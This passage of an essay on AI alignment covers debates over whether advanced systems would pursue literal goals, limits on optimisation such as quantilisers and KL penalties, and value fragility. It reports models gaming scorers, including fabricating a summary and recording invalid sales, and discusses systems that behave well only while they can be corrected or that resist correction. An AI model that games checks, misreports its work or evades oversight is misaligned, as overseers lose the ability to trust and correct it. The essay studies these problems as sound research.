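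Loosemore's main argument is that a superintelligence would know how its own reasoning can fail. It would know that some of its concepts have unclear boundaries, that new information can overturn its beliefs and that its probabilities may be wrong. It would also know that it often has to cut its reasoning short for lack of time or computing power. Suppose its programmers tell it that the drip plan comes from a design error, which is the kind of mistake it knows it can make. Loosemore thinks the scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

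Loosemore calls the assumption behind that answer the *doctrine of logical infallibility*. Under this doctrine, once the machine has reached a conclusion, no context can count against it, not even protests from everyone affected. He thinks no coherent system could follow this doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes.

He blames the doctrine on a picture of AI that he calls *canonical logical AI*. Such a system stores knowledge as symbols with clear meanings and combines them into statements by rules of logic. It has explicit goal statements and uses a formula to calculate expected utility, which it maximises. If somebody words a goal badly, nothing else in the system makes up for the error.

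His alternative is a *swarm relaxation* system, in which many small elements keep adjusting to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Most of these elements needn't represent anything on their own. The system's motives would work the same way. "Make people happy" would be tied to all the system's knowledge about happiness, consent and harm, so a plan to force drips on people would conflict with many constraints at once.

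Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a logical system with general intelligence, while about seven billion people already existed as constraint-based systems that had it. He also predicted that a logical system would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a constraint-based one.

Language models are neural networks, which Loosemore considers closer to his second design, and they don't consult an explicit utility formula when they answer a question. He was therefore right to doubt that general-purpose systems would have to be logic engines with a single written goal. But the seven billion humans he cites as examples don't show that constraint-based minds are kind, because people often understand why others object to something and do it anyway.

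The prediction about self-repair is even weaker. A system that maximises pleasure would judge a new design by how much pleasure it produced, so a version of itself that left people off the drip would score badly.

### Failing the earlier tests

In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), Kaj Sotala, who had previously argued on MIRI's side, restates the objection in a form that doesn't depend on any contradiction. He imagines programmers testing an AI system as they build it. They ask it to put a red block on a green block, turn off the lights, write a sonnet, and then discuss whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. As the requests become vaguer, the system needs to know more about what the programmers have in mind.

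A system that took "maximise human happiness" to mean putting everyone on a drip would be ignoring a huge amount of that knowledge. It should therefore have failed long before then, perhaps by writing a sonnet when someone asked it to move a block. Sotala accepts this criticism and calls many of the standard thought experiments misleading.

He still finds them useful for people who think that morality could be one short rule. But he says that Muehlhauser and Helm's paper, the source of the Golem Genie, ran two claims together:

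- The *indifference thesis*: an AI system can harm people without any hostility, just because it doesn't care about some of the things they care about.
- The *difficulty thesis*: it is so hard to get AI systems to care about human values in the right way that even sophisticated and careful attempts may fail.

Sotala thinks the paper supports the first claim but not the second. He once believed the second because human values are complicated and losing even one might be disastrous. He became less sure when researchers found that a program trained only to judge whether English sentences are valid also builds a detailed model of the world. He now defends a *weak difficulty thesis*, that human values are harder to learn and adopt than most other concepts, so an otherwise intelligent system might end up with different ones.

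One of his reasons is that a system could pass every test without adopting the values behind the answers. He describes a person with strong psychopathic traits who thought until late in life that crying was a strategy people used to get sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, and learned otherwise only when a partner cried over a real hurt.

Another reason is that an AI system might give the right answers only while people could still correct it, just as some people may behave well only because others can hold them to account. A commenter on *Magical Categories* saw the same problem in the smile example. The few smiles a machine could get early on by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with the number it could make later, so its main reason to behave well would be to gain their trust.

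### Knowing and caring

The usual reply to Loosemore is that a machine can know what people meant without being motivated by it. The slogan for this reply, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", is the title of a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) discusses the essay and quotes a MIRI research agenda that illustrates the idea with contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction still want what they wanted before, and don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent.

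Bensinger argues that programmers have to write the first version of a system's goal while they still understand human values imperfectly. The system may later understand those values better than they do, but it will still act on the goal they wrote. They could tell it to switch to the right values once it is clever enough to find them, but they would have to specify what counts as the right values, and a mistake there would cause the same problem.

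This also answers Loosemore's argument about fallibility, because a system can doubt its facts without doubting its goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system scores plans by pleasure alone and expects 100 units per person from the drip and 10 from an ordinary good life. To allow for its own mistakes, it assigns a 50 per cent chance to the drip not working at all. The drip's expected score is then 50, which is still higher than 10. The programmers' protests don't change that score, because they are strong evidence of what the programmers meant but not of how much pleasure the drip produces.

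The result changes if the system is uncertain about its goal. Suppose it gives equal weight to two readings of its instructions: that it should maximise pleasure, and that it should do what the programmers meant. Both readings give an ordinary good life a score of 10. Even if the drip is certain to work, forcing everyone onto it scores 100 on the first reading and −1,000 on the second. Its expected score is therefore −450, so the system leaves people alone. A system with this kind of uncertainty would behave as Loosemore expects, but someone has to build the uncertainty in.

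Loosemore suggests that the programmers could add checking code, which makes the machine compare its plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check first would rewire anyone before checking.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to be describing different machines. If no plan may skip the step of checking, Loosemore is right that the machine has to ask first. Yudkowsky is right about a machine that maximises approval, since changing the programmers is one way to raise it. Loosemore's version still needs a definition of a fair check, because otherwise the machine could follow the rule by asking a misleading question.

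The slogan is most convincing when applied to the kind of machine Bensinger had in mind, whose goal is stored separately from its knowledge. Such a machine uses its knowledge only to choose the means to its goal. A system that receives its goal in ordinary language must also use its knowledge to work out what the words require, so better understanding can change what it aims at, as Loosemore and Sotala expect. But their argument also depends on the system acting on what it has understood, and no amount of understanding guarantees that.

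### After language models

By 2023, people could put the question to a machine that understood English. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, should make MIRI's writers more optimistic. He doesn't accuse them of believing that AI would fail to understand human values. His argument separates three achievements:

- *Understanding* human values, which a system could do while lying about them or staying silent.
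- *Specifying* them, which means having a function people can consult to learn how good any outcome is.
- *Caring* about them, which means that the system tries to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett claims that GPT-4 had made good progress on the second problem. People could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's. He expected later models that also handle images to provide a "human value function" about as good as human judgement. He doesn't claim that this solves the third.

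A year later, Barnett regretted some careless wording and restated his main point. Around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety expected a general AI system to follow a slightly wrong goal rigidly to its extreme. Language models instead usually do what the user meant. He says the models act on the intended meaning as well as understand it.

### What the old examples were meant to show

In his 2024 preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a system's goal from its knowledge and notes that the wishing device in the story isn't an AI. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, similarly recalls people saying that of course an AI system could learn what it needed to know about value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care.

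Barnett replies that MIRI's writers used to describe both parts as hard. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he showed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic portrayal of AI. His first explanation for the flood was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

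Yudkowsky's essay on Hibbard, *Magical Categories*, supports both accounts. He wrote that novices think the problem is forcing an AI system to obey, when "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". This is almost exactly Barnett's specification problem. But the essay also supposes that the machine recognises smiles perfectly, and the result is still faces frozen in smiles.

The two sides may mostly disagree about timing. Barnett guesses that MIRI's writers expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, too late to be of use. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect models to handle language so well so early. One reviewer of Barnett's post says the old view was that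 a superintelligence could extract human values but would kill us first. On that account, Barnett is right that something MIRI expected to be hard turned out easier, but, as MIRI says, its central worry was about something else.

### A good judge under pressure

Barnett also suggests that, in principle, someone could connect such a value function to a maximiser and get a benevolent system. This is much more doubtful, because the function would be a learned proxy, like the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Its good answers to everyday questions are little evidence that the plans it scores highest would be good.

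Suppose a model's moral judgement is so good that it approves only one terrible plan in a million. Someone who tests it on 100 terrible plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a mistake. But a search that covers a billion terrible plans will include about 1,000 that the model approves. A maximiser that picks the plan with the highest score from the model could easily pick one of them.

Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand judgement better than a human's. He notes that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes asks only for the judgements that "you would make", not for those of an ideal moral thinker. That is a fair reading, but a person who approved one terrible plan in a million would be just as unsafe in this position, and nobody has ever had to judge the winner of such a search. Barnett mentions edge instantiation among the difficulties MIRI foresaw, but GPT-4's common sense about ordinary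 requests doesn't test it.

His later argument avoids this problem because it concerns models that follow instructions, with no maximiser attached. The argument depends on whether the models' good judgement governs what they do.

### Models that recognise their own cheating

Both sides accept that a model like GPT-4 can explain why drugging everyone isn't what people mean by happiness. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts on the EA Forum, Barnett considers whether such a model might understand morality without caring about it. He thinks this is possible but less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour is real and generalises well, as a person's might. He adds that this doesn't prove smarter systems will be easy to align.

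Researchers can't test this directly at full scale, but they can look for smaller cases in which a model knows what the user wants and does something else. In June 2025, METR reported that models which had exploited a scorer said, when questioned, that the user hadn't intended this. The models therefore knew what the user intended, or could work it out. But their answers don't show that they were using that knowledge when they cheated, because the question itself may have prompted them to think about it.

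Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which tested models in games, considers whether models that cheat have simply misunderstood the rules. A child playing Tower of Hanoi, for example, sometimes accidentally breaks the rule against putting a larger disc on a smaller one. But in some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged the rules and explicitly dismissed the legitimate options before cheating. Once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again, but this is weaker evidence than the reasoning, because a child who had misunderstood the rule would also keep breaking it.

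In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave leading models eight tasks in which an unintended action would score well. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. In another task, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every model exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the tasks. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

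They also tried telling models explicitly not to exploit particular features of a task, which reduced the cheating substantially but didn't eliminate it. Some of the cheating may therefore have come from unclear instructions, which fits Barnett's view that models mostly try to do what people mean. The cheating that continued despite explicit instructions is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

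Some of these tasks test caring better than others. In the coding tasks, one of the unit tests expected a wrong answer, and a model counted as cheating if its program passed every test. But the instructions had told it to pass the tests, so a model could be counted as cheating for being too obedient.

The clearest evidence of the cause comes from four pairs of models. In each pair, developers made the second model by training the first one further, mostly with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The second model exploited the scoring more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was about 300 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. But the extra training probably also rewarded answers that passed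 a check, and the models carried that habit into new tasks. It seems unlikely that the training made them worse at understanding what users want.

If a system that understood what we meant would still do this, Loosemore overlooks a second optimiser, the training process. He asks how a machine that understands people could pursue a plan they reject. But training also optimises for high scores, and it involves no understanding. It strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not the model could have told its developers that this wasn't what they meant.

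## Can an optimiser be made to stop short of the extreme?

A developer who can't write a complete criterion and doesn't trust a system to act on what people meant can still try to limit how hard the system searches. The proxy is still flawed, but it does less harm if the system never reaches the options where the flaw matters most.

### Goals with a ceiling

The simplest limit is a ceiling on the score. The owners could ask a system to get everyone in a town to rate their life at least 8 out of 10, with no extra credit for a 9. The system then has no reason to put people in a bliss loop to raise ratings further. But Yudkowsky's cauldron agent also had a ceiling, and it kept adding water to a full cauldron to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

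If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, those precautions add 0.0009 to the expected score, and the goal has no penalty for taking them. In the town, somebody might lose a job or a parent next month and give a low rating, and a sedative in the water supply would make that less likely. A penalty of 0.001 for each extra precaution would outweigh the gain, but the designer would have to define "precaution" and set the right penalty for every situation.

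A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold, such as 0.999, and doesn't look for a better one. If flooding the building and pouring in four buckets both pass, it has no reason to prefer the flood, but Yudkowsky points out that it has no reason to avoid it either. The choice then depends on how the system generates plans, and the system can choose an extreme plan if any step in that process maximises something. In his example, one step tries to save disk space, and a program that pours water for ever can be shorter than one that counts to four. The easiest way to reach the threshold might also be to build a maximiser and have it carry out the task.

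### Picking at random from the good plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different kind of limited optimiser in 2015, called a *quantiliser*. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a *base distribution*, which gives every plan a probability, such as the chance that a competent person would choose it.
2. Rank the plans by their proxy score.
3. Keep the best-scoring plans that together make up a chosen fraction *q* of the probability, such as 1 per cent.
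4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

The kept plans originally had a total probability of *q*. To raise this total to 1, the quantiliser divides each of their probabilities by *q*, and it gives every other plan a probability of zero. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before.

The same is true of any group of plans, including the group of all disastrous ones. If people choose a disastrous plan with probability *d*, the quantiliser does so with probability at most *d*/*q*. If ordinary plans are disastrous once in a million and the quantiliser picks from the top 1 per cent, the risk is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. The risk is that high only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1 per cent. A maximiser would certainly choose a disastrous plan if one had the highest score.

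This works even if nobody knows which plans are disastrous. The bound also applies to expected harm. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, picking from the top 10 per cent does at most ten times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times as much. A quantiliser used to reduce cancer is unlikely to choose a plan that spreads another fatal disease, because people hardly ever make such plans.

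*Best-of-n* sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, has a similar bound. The highest-scoring of 100 answers can be disastrous only if at least one of the 100 is, so the risk is at most 100 times that of a single answer. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls quantilisers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers can easily run a closely related method, best-of-*n* with a small *n*.

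### What the bound needs

The bound depends on the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error. If 10,000 recorded plans include no disaster, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk of disaster is below about 3 in 10,000. For a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent, the bound is then about 3 per cent. Showing that ordinary plans are disastrous less than once in a million would take about three million recorded plans without a disaster.

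The bound on harm also assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studies what happens when it leaves out benefits too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine-tenths of ordinary plans for raising a happiness score also bring friendship worth 1 point, the best-scoring tenth do harm worth 9, and the score includes neither effect. The two effects cancel out on average across the base distribution, but a quantiliser that keeps only the top tenth always does 9 points of harm.

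If the omitted benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Carey proves that, in this case, imitating people has the best guarantee when the omitted harms are also unlimited. If the harms are limited, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

Repeated choices are another problem. Suppose a disaster takes three separate steps, each of which people take once in 1,000 times, independently of the others. People would then cause the disaster once in a billion times. A system that picks each step from the top 1 per cent could take each one 1 time in 10, and cause the disaster once in 1,000 times. The designer could apply the quantiliser to whole plans instead, but would then need a trustworthy distribution over long sequences of actions.

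Quantilisers may also avoid the satisficer's problem of building a maximiser, if people rarely build one themselves. But if people's ordinary plans often include handing the job to a powerful AI system, the quantiliser's plans may too. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers.

### What a quantiliser gives up

If ordinary plans raise a wellbeing score by 5 points on average, and the gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the top 1 per cent of plans average about 10.3 points. This would be a large improvement for a health service. But a quantiliser that keeps the top 1 per cent can make a brilliant plan at most 100 times more likely than it is among human plans. If people would hit on a cure in one plan out of a billion, the quantiliser would find it at most once in 10 million tries. Marklund and colleagues write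 that the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do, and a quantiliser based on human plans loses much of that promise.

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One was a pinball game in which a player can score by keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. In another, a one-legged robot got points for leaning forward instead of for travelling, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers learned from recordings of people playing and beat the maximiser in all three tasks.

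Quantilisers did less well against a system that imitated the recordings. The strictest quantiliser clearly beat it in the robot task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, one of those two, so the theory didn't predict where the method would help. This may be partly because the learned systems only approximate true quantilisers. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey advises quantilising if some fairly common actions are much better than the average of what people do, and imitating otherwise.

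### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models commonly use a different limit. They start with a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and maximise

average proxy score − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's answers. For a quantiliser that keeps the top 1 per cent, the ratio is 100 for every answer it uses, so the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

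But a KL penalty limits only an average. A policy can make one kind of answer a billion times more likely while barely raising the KL divergence, if it still gives such answers rarely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty therefore fails when the reward model's scores have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of very large scores falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

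Suppose the reference model scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and high scores are due entirely to the reward model's errors. In this invented example, the reference model's average score is 1.5. Policy A scores above 1,000 in 1 per cent of its answers, compared with one in a billion for the reference model. Its average is 16.5 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.15. Policy B scores above a million in one answer out of 100,000. Its average is also 16.5, but its KL divergence is about 0.0003. By making the errors rarer and larger, a policy can keep the same average score while its KL penalty shrinks towards zero. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by less than half a point.

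Almost all of policy B's answers are as good as the reference model's, so its users gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the result is no worse than not optimising at all.

They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They think training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, which could still improve the answers. But they expect the failure if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the average score is high, a policy gains more by making its rare bad answers more extreme than by improving its ordinary ones.

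### Are the tails heavy in practice?

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly bell-shaped. The smaller model's scores for random text did too, but the larger model's were ambiguous.

They then searched for text that would get an extremely high score from the larger model. The best text they found was so unlikely that using it in 1 per cent of answers would give a KL divergence of about 13, comparable to taking the best of more than a million answers, but would raise the average score by less than 0.03. They didn't search all possible text, but this is some evidence that the failure isn't common in existing reward models.

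However, light tails alone don't make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have light tails, weakening the penalty leads to better and better answers, but their proof assumes that errors are independent of quality. They suspect that errors and quality were related in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose the true value of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers worth less than −1 or more than 1 exactly right. For the rest, its errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The errors therefore average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all the very highest scores go to answers worth 1 or less, because an error of 10 is far more common than an answer really worth 10.

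### Penalties that notice rare extremes

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*. The order-2 version averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios count for much more than under KL divergence. Higher orders give the largest ratios more weight. In the limit, only the largest ratio counts, and this is the quantity a quantiliser restricts.

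| Measure of distance from the reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 11.5 | 18.4 |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio (at least) | 16.1 | 29.9 |

KL penalises policy B less than policy A, while the other two measures penalise it more. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy score can rise, for a family of heavy tails thinner than a power law. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with text designed to attack the reward model, their penalty kept the proxy and gold scores in better agreement than KL did. Limiting the proxy score prevents the worst exaggeration, but it doesn't guarantee that the true goal improves.

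A penalty can also depend directly on how unfamiliar an answer is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a method for making agents explore. One network learns to predict another's output on familiar material, and tends to make large errors on anything unfamiliar. The original method rewards agents for finding material that produces large errors, but the adapted version lowers an answer's score when the error is large. The paper proves that this improves on best-of-*n*, but only in a simplified setting that it describes as unrealistic. The method would also reject some excellent answers because they are unfamiliar.

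### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A system could also stop short of the extreme because it is uncertain what its designers want. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written goal as evidence about the true one. Designers choose a goal that works in the situations they have in mind, so it may be weak evidence of what they want in other situations.

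"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target and prefers it to drive on dirt paths instead of grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer never thinks about it. A robot that simply maximises the written reward may drive straight through any lava it meets. The paper's robot infers that the designer could have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or fatal, so it plans for the worse possibility and goes round.

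A happiness score could work the same way. In ordinary lives, pleasure and friendship mostly rise together, so a designer who asks for pleasure might really want pleasure, friendship or an equal mix of the two. Suppose an ordinary good life scores 10 for each, while a life on a drug drip scores 100 for pleasure and 0 for friendship.

| Possible true goal | Ordinary good life | Drip |
|---|---|---|
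| Pleasure | 10 | 100 |
| Friendship | 10 | 0 |
| Half of each | 10 | 50 |
| *Average* | 10 | 50 |
| *Worst case* | 10 | 0 |

A system that averages the three still chooses the drip, even though it is uncertain. A system chooses the ordinary life only if it plans for the worst case.

This caution can rule out good options, because almost anything new is bad according to some possible goal. A system that always plans for the worst case might refuse a new cure for the same reason that it refuses the drip. It also protects only what appears in at least one of its candidate goals, so if none of them includes freedom, it will not guard against the loss of freedom.

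### Keeping what normally goes with success

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on concept extrapolation, wanted a system that could be less cautious without going to extremes. He imagined an AI system that has watched surgeons cut out tumours and received a score for each operation, based roughly on how few cancer cells remained. It can imitate the surgeons with a scalpel, remove the tumour more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. The laser and the acid are both new to it, and both score higher than the scalpel.

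To distinguish laser surgery from dissolving the patient in acid, the system looks at what else normally happens after a successful operation. The patients survive, often for years, and thank the surgeon. Because they live longer, they also earn more, pay more tax and are more likely to get dementia. Armstrong proposes that the system should raise the score while preserving this pattern. Laser surgery preserves it reasonably well, but acid doesn't because it kills the patient.

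Preserving the whole pattern would be absurd, because the system would have to keep the risk of dementia high and remind patients to file their tax returns. So Armstrong would have the system ask people which features they care about and which it may ignore. It would then improve the ones they care about, but stop when the pattern began to break down. For example, freedom from pain normally goes with an active life, so the system would stop relieving pain before it left people cheerfully drugged all day.

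Applied to "happy people", the method would probably rule out the bliss loop, since happy people usually have friends, make plans and grieve when someone dies. It might also flag a problem in the case of the woman who stayed happy after her son's death. But each feature needs a measure, and a system could fake the measures, for instance by filing a dead patient's tax return. Armstrong describes the method in words and doesn't test it.

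### How would a designer know where to stop?

Each method turns the question of what people want into a narrower question, but the designer still needs an answer to it.

| Method | What the designer chooses | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling or satisficer | A level that is good enough | Which plans reach that level, and how the system chooses between them |
| Quantiliser | The fraction of plans to keep | How often ordinary plans do serious harm |
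| KL or Rényi penalty | How far the policy may move | How common large errors are, and whether they go with bad answers |
| Inverse Reward Design | A set of possible goals | Whether the set covers everything people care about |
| Armstrong's method | The features to preserve | Which features matter, and whether the measures can be faked |

The clearest answer is the quantiliser. If ordinary plans carry a risk *d* of disaster and people accept a risk *r*, the designer should keep the top fraction *d*/*r* of plans. For example, if ordinary plans carry a risk of one in a million and people accept a risk of one in 100,000, the designer should keep the top 10 per cent.

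If *d* is uncertain, though, choosing the fraction by trial and error is dangerous. Suppose the disastrous plans are exactly the best-scoring millionth. Narrowing the selection from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.01 per cent improves the scores, but raises the risk of choosing a disastrous plan from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Even then, a few dozen trials would probably not turn up a disastrous plan. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

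Armstrong thinks his method is easier to calibrate, because people can say whether a feature matters but have no obvious way to choose a percentage. He still expects people to be overconfident and to find some proposals more attractive than they should, so he wants the system to begin with small changes and ask for feedback as it makes larger ones.

With language models, developers can look for the stopping point directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the *hacking threshold* as the point where more selection starts to reduce the true reward. One of its methods randomly varies the number of answers it selects from around a chosen average, so a developer can adjust the pressure in smaller steps than, say, from 7 answers to 8. Its algorithm finds the threshold exactly in a toy example, but the true reward there is a known formula. Karwowski and colleagues'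 stopping rule similarly requires a known limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

Another possibility is to check the answers that stronger optimisation would favour before training the model to give them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) tests this with a model that answered 3.1 per cent of questions wrongly and a judge that overrated some of the wrong answers. Optimising against the judge raised the error rate to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the judge with labels for the model's ordinary answers hardly helped at first, because almost all of those answers were correct. After 58 different answers had been labelled, the error rate was still 36.9 per cent.

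When the experimenters sampled more of the answers the judge would favour, they needed 450 draws to cover all 116 possible answers, compared with more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling. The corrected judge then brought the error rate below the original 3.1 per cent. But the experimenters already knew the right answers to these questions. To check a happiness score this way, they would have to ask people to judge lives unlike any that anyone has lived.

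## How much do these examples tell us about advanced AI?

The thought experiments about "happy people" describe which outcome would score highest. A bliss loop may well be the highest-scoring outcome for pleasure, but it would happen only if somebody built a system that aimed at that score, searched far enough to find the bliss loop, and created it before anyone stopped the system.

### Five premises

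It takes at least five more premises to get from "the maximum of this phrase is bad" to "an advanced system would bring it about".

| Premise | What supports it | What counts against it | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has a fixed goal | A system that judges changes by its present goal has a reason to keep that goal | Language models have no separately written goal, and instructions change what they work towards | Goals vary with instructions, but habits such as exploiting a scorer carry over to new tasks |
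| The goal is close to the literal phrase | Training rewards what developers can score, and scores leave things out | Models understand ordinary language, and developers ask them to use judgement | Models mostly act on the intended meaning, but sometimes exploit a scorer when they know the user wouldn't want it |
| The system pursues the goal without limit | Even a goal with a ceiling can reward extra certainty | Most tasks end, and developers can limit how far training moves a model | Agents push hard for a score within a task, which is much less than an unlimited goal |
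| It has access to extreme options | More capable systems search more widely and can use more tools | Some extreme outcomes may be impossible, and people can restrict what a system can reach | Agents have found answers that testers meant to hide, but they can't rebuild brains or populations |
| Nobody corrects it on the way | A system may resist changes that would lower its score, and slow harm is hard to notice | Developers, users and governments can intervene | OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but people might not notice a chatbot slowly replacing their friends |

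If the five premises were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 59 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 3 per cent. But the premises aren't independent. For example, a system with access to extreme options would probably also find it easier to avoid correction. Multiplying the chances may therefore make the conclusion look less likely than it is.

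### How fragile is value?

If almost any mistake in the goal is just as bad, it matters less whether the goal is close to the literal phrase. Yudkowsky argues that strongly optimising a slightly wrong statement of human values would lose almost all the value, which he calls the *fragility of value*. In his examples, a goal that omits only boredom could lead to a single excellent experience repeated for ever, and one that omits only consciousness could lead to a future full of beings that seem to flourish but feel nothing.

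In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument behind these examples, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. If the right utility function and a slightly wrong one become unrelated across all the outcomes a powerful optimiser can search, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong one is worth no more on average than one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter and energy contains almost nothing that people value.

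The argument assumes that the two functions become unrelated, and Carlsmith notes that its defenders need to say much more about when and why this happens. The earlier mathematical results show that this depends on the shape of the errors and on what the optimiser must give up to get a higher score. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), he adds that neither the familiar examples nor the abstract argument is enough to show when to expect fragility.

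He also points out that the argument seems to apply to people too, because it sets no minimum for how much two sets of values must differ. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of repeated bliss, Yudkowsky's example of a future that has lost its value. Classical utilitarians, who count both pleasure and suffering, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two hedonists with slightly different definitions of pleasure could find each other's perfect worlds worthless. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you can trust only yourself with the future, and perhaps not even yourself if reading another book or falling in love changes your values.

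Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He expects that many people would create a far better future than a machine that cares only about making paperclips. A defender of fragility could agree, arguing that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. His best guess is that the values of slightly different versions of one person would often converge, and he wouldn't be surprised if the futures other people would choose on reflection seemed pretty great to him. He presents this as an intuition, and it is weak evidence either way.

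Fragility also doesn't hold for some pairs of goals. Someone who wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with what a paperclip maximiser produces, though the maximiser wouldn't be satisfied with just one paperclip. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might not mind a universe of paperclips.

A small amount of what Carlsmith calls "niceness", which means placing some value on how things go by other people's standards, can also prevent disaster. Suppose a system has a million units of resources. It spends *a* on its own projects and *b* on 200 people, and it values the result at ln *a* + 0.001 ln *b*. It cares a thousand times more about its own projects, but it still gives the people about 999 units, almost exactly the 5 units each they had in the earlier example. If it values the result at *a* + 0.001*b* instead, it gives them nothing. So a little concern for people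 is enough only if the system values each extra unit for its own projects less as it gets more.

Carlsmith suggests that the problem is partly about the balance of power. People with different values can live together because nobody can rearrange the whole world to suit themselves. In a comment on the later essay, Barnett gives the example of an entirely selfish man. The rest of humanity has different values and billions of times more power, yet it mostly lets him keep his property and run his own life. Barnett hopes that powerful AI systems would treat people the same way.

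That hope depends on why people leave the selfish man alone. Barnett mentions laws, moral norms and respect for others, and AI systems might lack the last two. Carlsmith thinks that if agents with no interest in our welfare held nearly all the power, it would be unsurprising if they treated us badly. Having many competing AI systems, none of them a dictator, isn't enough to make a world safe.

### Mistakes that people could live with

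Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that small errors in a system's values would be fatal. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she notes that the usual examples leave out something important altogether, such as consciousness. This is like describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A person might make that mistake in a written description, but a program that has learned from many pictures of faces usually produces something that looks very like a face. She expects learned values to be imperfect in the same mild way. (She also suspects that a hundred people who spent a hundred years on a written description would get quite close.)

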